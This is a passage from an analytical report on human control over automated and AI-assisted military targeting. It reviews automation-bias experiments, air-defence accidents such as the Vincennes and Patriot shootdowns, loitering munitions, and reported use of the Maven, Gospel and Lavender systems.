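The two tasks also differed in what participants could check. A person can compare a plane's tail with a picture, but the symbol in the drone task had disappeared. The Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments from 2024 at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, in which participants decided whether to shoot with or without help from image-recognition software. In simple situations, where they trusted their own eyes, the software had no significant influence on their choices. Machine advice may therefore have the most influence in situations where people cannot check it, and armies have the most reason to buy it for those same situations.

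### Advice about whom to spare

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on a choice that, unlike identifying an aircraft, has no right answer. For three months, 62 US cadets on a military strategy course worked in a simulated command centre, 41 with a talking robot as an assistant and 21 with a human in the same role. Each cadet then considered an invented war and chose among five ways of dividing the deaths between soldiers and civilians. Sacrificing all the soldiers would mean about six million deaths, and sacrificing all the civilians about four million.

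The cadets first chose alone. Their adviser then recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, and 30 of the 62 changed their answer. When the adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 ended with their original answer.

The robot adviser swayed 49 per cent of its cadets and the human adviser 48 per cent, although with groups this small the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. Very few cadets wrote that they were simply following the adviser. One cadet in the robot group wrote "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and others in that group had similar doubts, yet the group was swayed about as often as the cadets with a human adviser.

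No group went without advice or received the two recommendations in the reverse order. Some of the movement may therefore come from answering the same question three times, and the second recommendation had the advantage of matching many cadets' initial view. The first shift is more worrying for targeting, because nearly half of these future officers changed their minds after a short written recommendation, mostly towards accepting more civilian deaths.

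In a doctoral dissertation on civilian dilemmas, Wolff also found that AI-generated advice swayed people about as much as human advice. But in those dilemmas, advice to respect a moral rule reliably changed choices, while advice to pursue the best total outcome had little effect. The cadets may have been more open to advice based on total outcomes because of their profession, their months with the adviser or the way the question presented the totals.

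In the military experiments reviewed here, the advice was an identification, a yes or no, or a prepared recommendation. None of them tested a system that could respond to objections. An officer who questions a language model can get a fluent answer to each doubt, and these answers could either reveal that a recommendation is weak or persuade the officer to drop a good objection.

### Feeling in control and having control

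Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the feeling of causing something through one's own action. It differs from human agency, which is a capacity, and a person can have either without the other.

The simplest way to measure people's sense of agency is to ask how responsible they felt, but they may give whatever answer makes them look good. Researchers therefore also use an indirect measure called intentional binding. When people act on purpose, the interval between the act and its effect seems shorter than the same interval after an involuntary movement. In a typical test, a participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the gap. If the gap was 500 milliseconds and she estimates 350, the binding is 150 milliseconds. Researchers take weaker binding as a sign of a weaker sense of agency.

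In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) applied the method to automation. Their participants flew a simulated aircraft, and binding weakened as the automation took over more of the task.

Later results with soldiers are less clear. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023), in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, ran a pilot study with 31 Belgian cadets as drone operators. A radar display showed groups of ten allied soldiers and, in most rounds, one enemy. If the cadets left the enemy alone, five allies would be lost. An attack would kill the enemy but could also kill 10, 20 or 30 allies nearby, with a probability between 10 and 50 per cent. For 20 allies at 30 per cent, the expected loss from attacking is six, so holding fire would lose fewer allies. In one block of rounds, the cadets had only a range marker to help them estimate the losses. In another, a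 scale showed the risk, and in a third, the software recommended whether to attack.

On a scale from -100 to 100, the cadets' felt responsibility was 84 with the range marker, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation. Neither binding nor the share of attacks changed significantly. The cadets made slightly better decisions with the recommendation than with the risk scale, choosing the option with the lowest expected loss in 96 per cent of rounds rather than 93 per cent.

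Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, used a similar task with 36 Belgian cadets and officers, adding risks to civilians and infrastructure. Felt responsibility averaged 75 without AI and 69 with it, and was slightly lower when participants had 4 seconds to decide rather than 15. The researchers had expected time pressure to make people rely more on the AI, but the only effect on attacks they report is that of scenario type. They still link the lower ratings to over-reliance, which goes beyond the data because people can feel less responsible and still make the same decisions.

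In two online experiments by Le (2026), people who believed that an artificial partner might also act in their task reported less control but showed stronger binding. Findings of weaker, unchanged and stronger binding are hard to reconcile if binding simply measures agency. Another study that Salatino and her co-authors cite suggests that mental workload also affects binding, so a busy operator's time estimates may change for reasons unrelated to authorship.

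Neither measure shows whether a person has control. The cadets in the Belgian pilot study had the same power over the outcome in all three blocks, because they could attack or hold fire whatever the software recommended, but their felt responsibility fell by 25 points. Conversely, in the drone task of Holbrook and colleagues, participants who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident when the robot agreed with them, even though it agreed at random.

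So operators may have more or less control over an attack than they feel they have. Feeling less responsible could still matter if it leads people to check less carefully. The Belgian experiments do not establish that link, since the cadets' choices did not get worse.

### Whether a person and a machine do better together

If a person is added to improve accuracy, the person and the software together should make fewer mistakes than the software alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They analysed 370 results from 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where Almaatouq teaches. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks. Combinations did well at creating content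 and in tasks where people alone had outperformed the AI.

A human-machine pair can do better than its weaker member alone but worse than its stronger one. Suppose an analyst alone is right 80 per cent of the time, the software 90 per cent and the two together 86 per cent. An army that had only analysts would gain six points by giving them the software, but ten by letting the software decide. The pair does four points worse than the software alone because the analyst overrules the software more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

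An average over so many different tasks cannot predict the result for one targeting cell. The experiments also used older systems. If AI has since become better than people at more tasks, fewer tasks now meet one of the conditions for a gain, which was that the person alone did better than the AI alone.

How much a reviewer helps depends largely on how many errors she catches. In a hypothetical example, software nominates 1,000 targets, and 100 of them are wrong. The reviewer wrongly rejects 45 (5 per cent) of the 900 correct nominations and approves the other 855. The table shows how the results change as she catches fewer of the 100 errors.

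| Share of errors caught | Wrong targets approved | All targets approved | Wrong share of approved targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 865 | 1.2% |
| 70% | 30 | 885 | 3.4% |
| 50% | 50 | 905 | 5.5% |
| 30% | 70 | 925 | 7.6% |
| 10% | 90 | 945 | 9.5% |
| 5% | 95 | 950 | 10.0% |

In the bottom row, she rejects right and wrong nominations at the same rate, so the approved list contains the same proportion of errors as the original. A superior who saw only that she had rejected 50 nominations might conclude that she was checking carefully.

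More accurate targeting software can lead a person to approve more wrong targets if it makes her less careful. Suppose she reviews 1,000 nominations, of which 10 per cent are wrong, and catches 70 per cent of the errors. She approves 30 wrong targets. If the software improves until only 5 per cent of its nominations are wrong, but her catch rate falls to 30 per cent because she so rarely finds an error, she approves 35. At that catch rate, the software's error rate would have to fall below about 4.3 per cent before she approved fewer than the original 30.

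A second reviewer helps if the two make different mistakes. If two reviewers each catch half of the errors independently, 25 of the original 100 would get through. If both look at the same misleading image and miss the same errors, 50 would get through, as with one reviewer.

None of these experiments gives a realistic catch rate for the table. About half the advice in the aircraft test was wrong, and Holbrook's robot gave its advice at random. Errors in a working system should be much rarer, and rare errors are easier to miss. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and her co-authors, found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has learned to trust good software might therefore catch a smaller share of errors than the volunteers did.

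### Tests of remedies

One proposed remedy for automation bias is to have people decide before they see the advice. Participants in the aircraft test, the drone experiments and the soldiers-or-civilians dilemma all did so, yet many changed their answers after seeing the advice. In the drone task, most did. Answering first therefore does not prevent automation bias, but it may reduce it. These studies cannot show by how much, because they had no comparison group that saw the advice first. Recording first answers would also let an army count how often the software changes a decision and in which direction.

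The nearest evidence on forced delay, which would make a person wait before approving, comes from experiments with shorter and longer deadlines. Salatino and colleagues summarise two of them. In 2022 Rieger and Manzey gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to screen X-rays of luggage. Time pressure affected performance with and without decision support, and people agreed with many of the wrong recommendations. In 2024 Tatasciore and Loft gave people 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject automated advice on assigning uncrewed vehicles to missions. With less time, people detected fewer of the automation's errors.

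These results support giving people enough time, but a longer deadline differs from a compulsory wait. Another ten seconds helps people who want to check a target, but those who have stopped checking can just wait for the button to light up.

A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, as reported by Kahn and her co-authors, found that the most effective designs get people to examine the output critically and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple, or that take a lot of mental effort to follow, can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For example, a note that a building "matches known weapons stores" gives an analyst a reason to agree, but she could find grounds to disagree if she had a link to the original video, including the hours when families came and went.

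These military studies only partly tested the effect of displaying uncertainty. In the aircraft task, the description of the adviser covered its testing in general, not its certainty about the particular plane. The cadets paid attention to the description, but it could not improve their accuracy because the researchers chose right and wrong advice at random, whichever of the two descriptions they used. A displayed probability is useful only if it is accurate, so about 80 in 100 of the nominations that software marks as 80 per cent certain should be correct. Users also need to see enough results to know that this is so.

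*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends training together with better design and organisational procedures, drawing on case studies of Tesla cars, airliners and air defence. The West Point comparison is encouraging but cannot separate the effect of training from that of selection. An academy could settle this by training a randomly chosen half of a class and then testing everyone. It would have to count correct nominations rejected as well as wrong ones accepted, because a course that only taught suspicion would make reviewers reject more of both.

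### From volunteers at a screen to crews under fire

Experiments with volunteers can establish cause. In Holbrook's experiment, a robot agreed or disagreed at random with participants' identifications. Participants reversed most of their identifications when the robot disagreed but only about 1 per cent when it agreed, so the robot's answer must explain the difference. The robot had also stressed that the final decision was theirs, so formal authority over a decision does not protect a person from bad advice.

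The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over to a trained crew. Unlike the volunteers, crews usually know their system's record, which could help them recognise its typical mistakes or make them stop looking for mistakes. Findings on experience from other fields are mixed. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites research in which inexperienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI system, but also a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more likely than novices to miss something the automation had not flagged.

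Kahn's team could not test whether people overlook problems that a machine fails to flag, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. An army that relied on these experiments alone would know something about how people accept false alarms but almost nothing about such omissions.

The volunteers also had little at stake. West Point cadets earned 0.1 per cent of the points in a course for completing the survey, whatever they answered. If a crew under fire refuses a correct recommendation, people they know may die, and if they accept a wrong one, they may kill civilians or their own side. Fear of wrongly refusing could make them follow the machine more often, while fear of wrongly accepting could make them hesitate. These experiments don't indicate which fear would be stronger.

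Refusal is also harder inside a hierarchy. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a brain-imaging study, officer cadets showed a weaker implicit sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even when disobeying was the kinder choice. Rejecting a software recommendation may feel like disobedience, even though it is not, if a commander has made clear that he expects the target list approved by noon. Experiments that test volunteers alone at a screen do not reproduce the pressure from a commander or from a colleague who has already approved the target.

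Researchers could close part of this gap by studying working crews in a simulator. The crews would use one system for several weeks, in their normal ranks and shifts. Perhaps one nomination in fifty would contain an error, and some civilians would trigger no alert. Researchers could then compare the first week with the last to see whether the crews caught a smaller share of the system's errors. They could add noise, fatigue and a shouting superior, but they cannot ethically put the crews in real danger, so the effect of fear would remain unknown.

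## What weapons already in service show

Fear, fatigue and rank affect crews who operate weapons in war, but experiments mostly leave these factors out. Interviews with working staff show how an ordinary strike proceeds. Accident inquiries reconstruct a few engagements that went wrong, sometimes minute by minute.

### A pilot who never sees the target

People often judge new weapons against a pilot who looks at a target and decides to bomb it. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, Ekelhof (2019) compared the concept of meaningful human control with what armed forces do, and concluded that the concept is not the only or the best way to describe the human role. Her research included targeting courses, exercises, war games, and interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners. Her ICRC blog post, *Autonomous weapons* (2018), follows one routine mission.

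An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound with satellite-guided bombs at night, in cloud and heavy rain. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target. Before take-off, the pilot receives a package that describes the compound and gives its coordinates, the aim points, the expected harm to civilians, the recommended weapons and the weather. The pilot loads the coordinates and flies within range of the compound, but cannot see it through the cloud. A computer suggests the best moment for release, the pilot presses a switch, and the bombs steer themselves. Because the staff expects little harm to civilians, the pilot often needs no further permission. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or assesses whether the strike is legal. If the mission is assigned during the flight, the pilot may not even know what kind of target it is.

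This pilot does little more than Article 36's person at the fire button. Ekelhof thinks one could argue either way about whether the pilot has meaningful control, and would rather ask how the military organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions. She calls this "distributed control", meaning that planners, analysts, lawyers, commanders and crews each hold part of it. In her account the control belongs mostly to people, whereas Bode's distributed agency includes the machines.

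The case is a useful baseline because it is ordinary. A rule that required whoever releases a weapon to have looked at the target would forbid much accepted bombing. But the arrangement works only while the staff's information about the compound stays accurate. If guards moved forty prisoners into it at dusk, the pilot could not notice, so someone at headquarters would have to be watching and able to reach the aircraft. People also chose this particular compound. If a weapon searched a whole district for compounds, no person would have chosen the one it attacked, so the F-16 case does not show that autonomous weapons change nothing.

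Interviews are also biased, because practitioners tend to describe a procedure as it should work and are less likely to bring up times when an adviser only skimmed the file.

### Twenty-eight air defence systems

Air defence crews can prepare much less, because the target arrives unannounced. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states operate. They range from ships' guns such as the Phalanx to ballistic missile interceptors. To gauge how much room each system leaves a person, Bode and Watts looked for data on how long it takes in automatic mode to fire after detecting a target, and how many targets it can handle at once. Several short-range systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir, reportedly need about six seconds. The Russian S-400 takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets at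 once.

These figures come from manufacturers' marketing, ministries' press releases, news reports and existing databases. The researchers did not watch crews or tests, and they could not know the rules of engagement, which determine whether a crew uses automatic mode at all. They call their entries indicative and warn that ministries and manufacturers rarely publish failed tests. The catalogue is therefore better evidence of the systems' capabilities than of how crews use them.

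Bode and Watts conclude that human control has become "meaningless" in that operators lack the time and the understanding of the system to deliberate, and in that each upgrade has left them with a little less to decide. They think an operator needs to understand how the system picks targets and where it is weak, know the situation outside, and be able to question the output as well as abort. These conditions resemble the AutoPractices Project's three parts of agency. The response times support the claim about deliberation fairly directly, at least for automatic mode. Bode and Watts use accidents to show how control fails in practice.

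### USS *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship had the Aegis combat system, but a person decided to fire. Captain Rogers had about four minutes to decide after the airliner appeared on radar. His ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the airliner had taken off from an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and sent warnings. Nobody answered, probably because the airliner's pilot was not monitoring the channels they used.

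The Pentagon's investigators, whose findings Bode and Watts summarise, judged that Aegis had performed as designed. The system showed the airliner climbing, but the crew told the captain that it was descending. A change of track number may explain the confusion. Aegis had automatically switched the airliner's number from 4474 to 4131, and 4474 had passed to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up 4474 would have read the altitude of that descending aircraft. The captain did not know about the switch. The officer responsible for air warfare could have checked the airliner's altitude on the system himself but did not.

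A nearby frigate, the *Sides*, analysed the same radar data. Its captain held fire because the aircraft had not behaved like a combat aircraft, and his specialists identified its civilian transponder code at almost the moment the *Vincennes* fired. The *Sides* is the closest these cases come to a control group, but the comparison is poor because it had no Aegis and was not one of the two ships in the gunfight.

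The captain of the *Vincennes* was also working under rules that the Navy had loosened after the opposite mistake. In May 1987 the crew of the frigate *Stark* watched an Iraqi jet for an hour. Their captain decided not to engage it, and the jet's two missiles killed 37 sailors.

The investigators named combat stress as a probable and significant factor in the shootdown. The Navy then ran a seven-year research project on how crews use such systems, and it redesigned parts of the Aegis interface.

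### The Patriot in Iraq, 2003

According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, a US Patriot battery shot down a Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March 2003, killing both crew members. The Patriot had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the battery's crew thought they were defending themselves.

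Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defence rules and that no single cause was to blame. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered the battery's electronic challenge, had failed. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover the many types in the world, though the crew needed to worry only about those Iraq might have. The battery was also operating "autonomously", meaning apart from the wider air defence network. Its crew had about one minute to decide, and their training had taught them to engage early and trust the system. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh from training made the decision, according to a book that Bode and Watts cite.

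Ten days later, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In between, a battery locked its radar onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired on the battery without hurting anyone. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported that the two shootdowns made up 18 per cent of the Patriot's engagements in the invasion (two of eleven).

American commanders had set the batteries to a high degree of automation. The accounts that Bode and Watts quote differ on what people must still do in automatic mode. In one, a human has to make only the final launch decision. In another, the system can fire without further human action once the crew has put it into "ready" status. The battery's crew evidently decided to fire on the Tornado, so this is a case of a person accepting a wrong classification, not of a machine firing on its own.

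The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed the Patriot's performance. MIT Technology Review reports that the panel called the system a "substantial success" for shooting down eight Iraqi missiles and possibly a ninth, but thought the coalition had deployed too many batteries (62). According to SpaceNews, the panel also concluded that the Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. The identification equipment had performed badly in many earlier exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

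The operators' skills had declined too. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that officers had trained for twelve years mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied".

Afterwards the Army required batteries to obtain permission from the Air Force before engaging. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the 1970s, thought this took the system out of combat, because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission. Crews now train slightly longer, but in much the same way. Specialists at the Army Research Laboratory planned tests of better training, but these did not go as intended and led to no significant change.

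### Flight 752, 2020

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian Tor-M1, a vehicle-mounted short-range missile launcher, fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran and killed all 176 people aboard. A few hours earlier Iran had attacked bases in Iraq that housed American troops and was expecting retaliation.

Bode and Watts base their account mostly on press reports from that month. A Revolutionary Guards commander said that crews had received several warnings of incoming cruise missiles. The operator sought permission to fire but could not get through because the network was jammed or busy, and he had about ten seconds to decide. A Tor usually works alone, without information on civilian air traffic. Even so, the aircraft's speed, altitude and position in a civilian corridor should have suggested an airliner.

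No official confirmed at the time which mode the crew was using. Bode and Watts infer that it was manual, since an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile for the automatic classification to confuse the two. Consistent with this inference, Iran's civil aviation authority later reported that the crew had moved the launcher without realigning its radar, so the heading they saw was wrong by more than 100 degrees, and that they had fired without approval. Iranian officials had first called a missile strike impossible and then blamed human error.

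| | *Vincennes* | Patriot and the Tornado | Tor and Flight 752 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided to fire | The captain | The battery's crew, on the software's classification | The operator, apparently in manual mode |
| Time available | About four minutes | About one minute | About ten seconds |
| What the system showed | A climbing aircraft, under a new track number | An anti-radiation missile | An aircraft on a false heading |
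| What the crew could have done | Checked the altitude again | Held fire and sought another unit's radar picture, if they could reach one | Held fire when nobody answered |
| What followed | Research and a new interface | Outside authorisation, slightly longer training | Denial, then blame for an individual's error |

### Machine, crew and organisation

The Tornado case comes closest to a machine error, since the Patriot's software misclassified a friendly jet. But people had chosen the software's criteria, so the error partly reflects a judgement about which kind of mistake would be worse. If engineers define a missile too narrowly, the system will miss one that flies a little slower or arrives at an unusual angle, but if they define it too broadly, the system will classify friendly aircraft as missiles.

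The crew of the *Vincennes* disregarded a system that was right, although automatic renumbering made their mistake easier. Bode and Watts use the case to show that complex systems are too much for their operators. It is weak evidence that automation takes decisions away from people, because the decision was the captain's and he had several minutes to make it. It is better evidence that a person's approval may not prevent a disaster. Telling operators to trust machines less would have helped the Patriot's crew, who trusted theirs too much, but not the crew of the *Vincennes*.

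The Tor's crew made at least two errors, leaving the radar misaligned and firing without approval. Their superiors had made those errors far more dangerous by letting airliners take off from Tehran while warning air-defense crews of cruise missiles, and by relying on a network that failed when an operator needed it. If they had grounded civilian flights, a mistaken shot would not have hit an airliner.

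Poor organisation contributed to all three disasters, and the number of Patriot batteries is a good example. Suppose a battery mistakes one friendly flight in 100,000 for a missile. If 1,000 flights a day each pass ten batteries, the force will make such a mistake about once every ten days. Operators cannot see or reduce this risk from their consoles, but halving the number of batteries along each route would reduce it to about one mistake every twenty days, with the same software and crews.

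Bode and Watts hold that the interaction between operator and machine at the moment of use is the decisive part of meaningful control, whereas Ekelhof thinks that focusing on the operator misses most of the people who matter. The inquiries mostly support Ekelhof on prevention. Planners could have repaired the identification equipment, narrowed the missile criteria or closed the airspace well beforehand, and each measure would have protected many flights. But they did none of this in time, which left only the crew able to prevent the shot. An armed force that accepts Ekelhof's account therefore still has to decide which errors the operator should be able to catch.

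### Loitering munitions and the last stretch of flight

A loitering munition has far more time than an air defence gun, because it can circle before it attacks. Armed forces have used loitering munitions in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria and Ukraine.

*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) examines whether these weapons, too, have changed accepted ideas of human control, using evidence that includes a catalogue of 24 systems. In most existing systems, a human authorises strikes against targets the system has designated, according to Royal Holloway's *Dr Tom Watts publishes new report on loitering munitions*. In a post for the Red Cross's law blog, Bode and Watts (2023) argue that the weapons set problematic precedents and that states urgently need legally binding rules.

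An operator who authorises a target that software has designated can have control in name only, like the analyst with 100 nominations. But a loitering munition with a camera and a working radio link may give its operator more control than older weapons do. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell, whereas this operator can see children beside a lorry and call off the attack. If the link fails and the software keeps searching for targets, the munition can be harder to control than a shell.

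Links fail constantly in Ukraine, where both sides jam radio signals, and a low-flying drone can also lose contact behind trees or buildings. Software can take over the final approach in three ways:

- **Following:** the pilot marks a vehicle, and the software steers towards that vehicle.
- **Finding again:** the software loses the marked vehicle, perhaps behind smoke, and resumes with whatever matches it best.
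- **Choosing:** the software searches an area and attacks something that fits a description.

A drone that only follows its target resembles a homing missile, because a person has picked the target, while a drone that chooses its own target is an autonomous weapon. A drone that loses its target and finds it again falls between the two, since the best match may be a different vehicle. Even when a drone only follows, nobody can call off the attack if someone walks up to the vehicle during the last 500 metres, which take 18 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour.

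The public evidence rarely separates these three. Bode cites reports from Ukraine by the journalist David Hambling, written in 2023 and 2024, which could describe drones that follow a target their pilot approved half a minute earlier. The reports are reasonable grounds for thinking that some drones finish an attack alone, but they do not establish how many choose their own targets or how often those choices are wrong.

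Companies that supply Ukraine advertise guidance modules that keep a drone on its target after the link to the pilot drops. A manufacturer's demonstration can establish that a module works in conditions the manufacturer picked. A video of a hit does not show whether the pilot still had a signal, and a processor found in wreckage may not show how the crew had set it. Flight logs would be much better evidence because they could show when the pilot marked a target, when the link failed and whether the drone hit that target.

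### Whether practice has lowered the standard

Bode and Watts argue that states created a norm, an understanding of what is appropriate that guides behaviour, without discussing it. In their account, armed forces came to treat a minimal human role as normal as they bought, upgraded and used air defence systems. Diplomats then began negotiating about meaningful human control as though the question were still undecided.

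The strongest support for the claim is a US law that since 1987 has forbidden ballistic missile defences to use lethal force except by "affirmative human decision", but nobody has defined the phrase. Hawley, who discusses the Patriot's "lethal autonomy" in a 2017 paper for CNAS, thinks the law changed little and that an army can satisfy it with not much more than a "warm body" at the console. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, wrote in 2020 that the Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to remain under meaningful control.

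However, the campaigners accepted these systems on the grounds that they attack munitions, work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, and give a human the chance to override them. People can accept a weapon for such reasons without having grown used to a lower standard. The earlier standard may not have been higher, either. Bode and Watts document decades of upgrades but do not show that crews once deliberated over each incoming missile, and Ekelhof's pilot suggests that people on the front line often knew little about a target even in crewed aircraft. The aftermath of the accidents is also mixed evidence. The US Navy redesigned its screens and the US Army required outside permission to fire, which indicates that neither had accepted the result, but the Army left its training mostly unchanged.

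Defenders of automatic air defence reply that no person could do the job in time. Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then director of the US Missile Defense Agency, said in 2019 that modern missile speeds left no alternative to using AI. Arithmetic supports him for the fastest threats. A missile flying at 900 metres a second covers 15 kilometres in under 17 seconds. If the defensive system needs six seconds, a person has less than eleven to notice the missile, understand the situation and decide. Several missiles may arrive together, and requiring a person to deliberate about each one would sometimes make defence impossible.

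The number of lives the systems save is harder to establish. After the 1991 Gulf War, officials credited the Patriot with destroying 79 per cent of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel, but a congressional report put its success rate below 9 per cent. The 2003 record of eight or nine missiles shot down is better, but nobody knows how many people those missiles would have killed. The important question is whether additional checks would have saved the three airmen who died and still let no missile through, not whether the system saved more people than it killed.

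Some checks clearly would not have slowed crews down in combat, because militaries can repair identification equipment and teach officers to recognise aircraft before a war. The need for speed excuses the Patriot's automatic mode, but it does not excuse the Army for spending years cutting its crews' experience and training because the machine seemed so capable. These cuts are Bode and Watts's best evidence, since they show that the Army had come to expect less of the person at the console.

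A compromise that let systems fire automatically at missiles but required a human decision for aircraft would not have protected the Tornado, because the Patriot had classified it as a missile. Any rule that depends on the type of target also depends on the software that identifies the type, so it needs a second source of information, such as another radar or a list of friendly flight paths.

The argument from speed does not easily apply to loitering munitions. A drone that can circle for an hour leaves its operator plenty of time to decide while its link works. Users want autonomy mainly because of jamming, but a commander whose drone has lost contact can usually let it crash in a field, while a ship's captain with a missile fifteen seconds away has to respond. States that accept automatic defence because the captain has so little time need not accept autonomous attack as well.

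### The cases nobody investigates

All the episodes that Bode and Watts study in detail are failures. They chose these cases partly because journalists and analysts had covered them thoroughly, and a crew's correct decision not to fire on an airliner doesn't lead to an inquiry. The cases can therefore be used to study how control breaks down, but not to estimate how often it does.

Two of the Patriot's eleven engagements, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. Someone deciding whether to trust a launch needs that figure, but someone planning flights needs to know the risk that a Patriot will shoot down any one friendly flight. If, say, 20,000 friendly flights passed within range during the invasion, that risk was one in 10,000. Inquiries count launches but seldom count the flights that passed safely.

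Some of the worst cases are also the most poorly documented. A Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing 298 people. Investigators established the type of missile and the launch area, but it remains uncertain which mode the crew was using and how well they were trained. The launcher seems to have operated without its usual command vehicle and search radar. This evidence is too limited to judge whether automation was to blame.

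A crew can stop checking reliable software without any effect on the crew's record, so uneventful use does not prove good control either. Near misses might reveal that a crew has stopped checking, but they often stay hidden. The F-16 incident became known after the pilot had fired on a friendly battery. If he had flown out of range instead, the only evidence might have been anecdotes, as with the close calls of 1991.

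Ekelhof's interviews partly correct the imbalance, because she asked about routine work. Armed forces could correct more of it by recording radar tracks and operators' actions during ordinary shifts and reviewing a random sample. They would learn how often crews questioned a classification, how long they took and how often they were right to object. Airlines analyse data from uneventful flights to find risky habits before they cause a crash. Armed forces could keep a similar analysis secret and publish only the totals.

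## What AI-assisted targeting in recent wars shows

Public accounts of AI-assisted targeting in Gaza, Iran and Ukraine come from unnamed officers, company statements, official denials and, for one strike, a United Nations inquiry. They do not rest on records of routine work. This evidence is weaker than that from the *Vincennes* and Patriot inquiries, where investigators could reconstruct events in detail.

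Terms like "human in the loop" are least useful for AI decision support systems, because a person always has the final say. Bode told diplomats in June 2026 that these systems perhaps best illustrate why a human's presence does not guarantee control.

### From raw data to a nominated target

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains the main American system with the help of Pentagon demonstrations, interviews and unpublished documents from its maker, Palantir. Such sources are better on how the software should work than on how a hurried staff uses it. A target goes through roughly six steps:

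1. Engineers connect the data feeds, and the software combines them on one map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed Maven from 179 sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in drone and satellite pictures with a yellow box. Other systems score people or buildings by how closely their data resemble known cases.
3. An analyst confirms or rejects the label.
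4. The staff uses the software to rank the candidates against the aims of the operation.
5. The software proposes aircraft or missiles for the strike, and a planner compares them by time, distance and fuel.
6. Lawyers and commanders review the target, and a user can order the strike from the same screen.

The user's options narrow well before the last step. A report in an unconnected system cannot affect the map, and an object that scores just below the threshold never reaches an analyst. In step 3, the analyst has to say whether the box contains a lorry, which is easier than deciding whether anyone should attack it. By step 5, the planner is comparing missiles. The analyst or the planner could reopen an earlier question, but nothing on the screen prompts them to.

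Language models may narrow the options further. CSIS describes them as a way to question the system in ordinary language, find patterns across thousands of detections and develop courses of action. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Maven used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. A lawyer who receives such a draft starts from the case for attacking. If the software also drafted objections, the lawyer could weigh them against that case.

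### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's Gospel system (Habsora in Hebrew) nominates buildings as targets. According to a 2023 report by the Israeli magazine +972, summarised in The Conversation, the system generates targets "almost automatically". One former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory". Common Dreams reports that it nominates dozens of buildings and structures in a day.

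In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 and Local Call, Abraham (2024) reported that the Israeli army had used the AI targeting system Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. Nover's *Israel’s lethal AI* puts the number at 37,000. According to Dawn's *Israeli officers say AI permitted killing 15-20 civilians* (2024), Abraham's sources were six intelligence officers who had served during the Gaza offensive and had worked with the system.

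The officers' most important allegations are about how little people checked Lavender's output. According to the passages that Longreads (2024) reprinted, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists early in the war without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence. One source said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers knew that the system made what they regarded as errors in about 10 per cent of cases. +972 Magazine (2024) reported that staff treated its output "as if it were a human decision".

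At 20 seconds per name, ten officers could review all 37,000 names in about 21 hours of work each. If a tenth of the names were wrong, the list contained 3,700 mistakes, and checking the target's sex would catch only those in which the software had marked a woman. The true error rate could be higher or lower, since it depends on who counts as a militant. Lavender occasionally marked people with only a loose connection to an armed group, and an officer with a broad definition of "militant" might not have counted them as errors.

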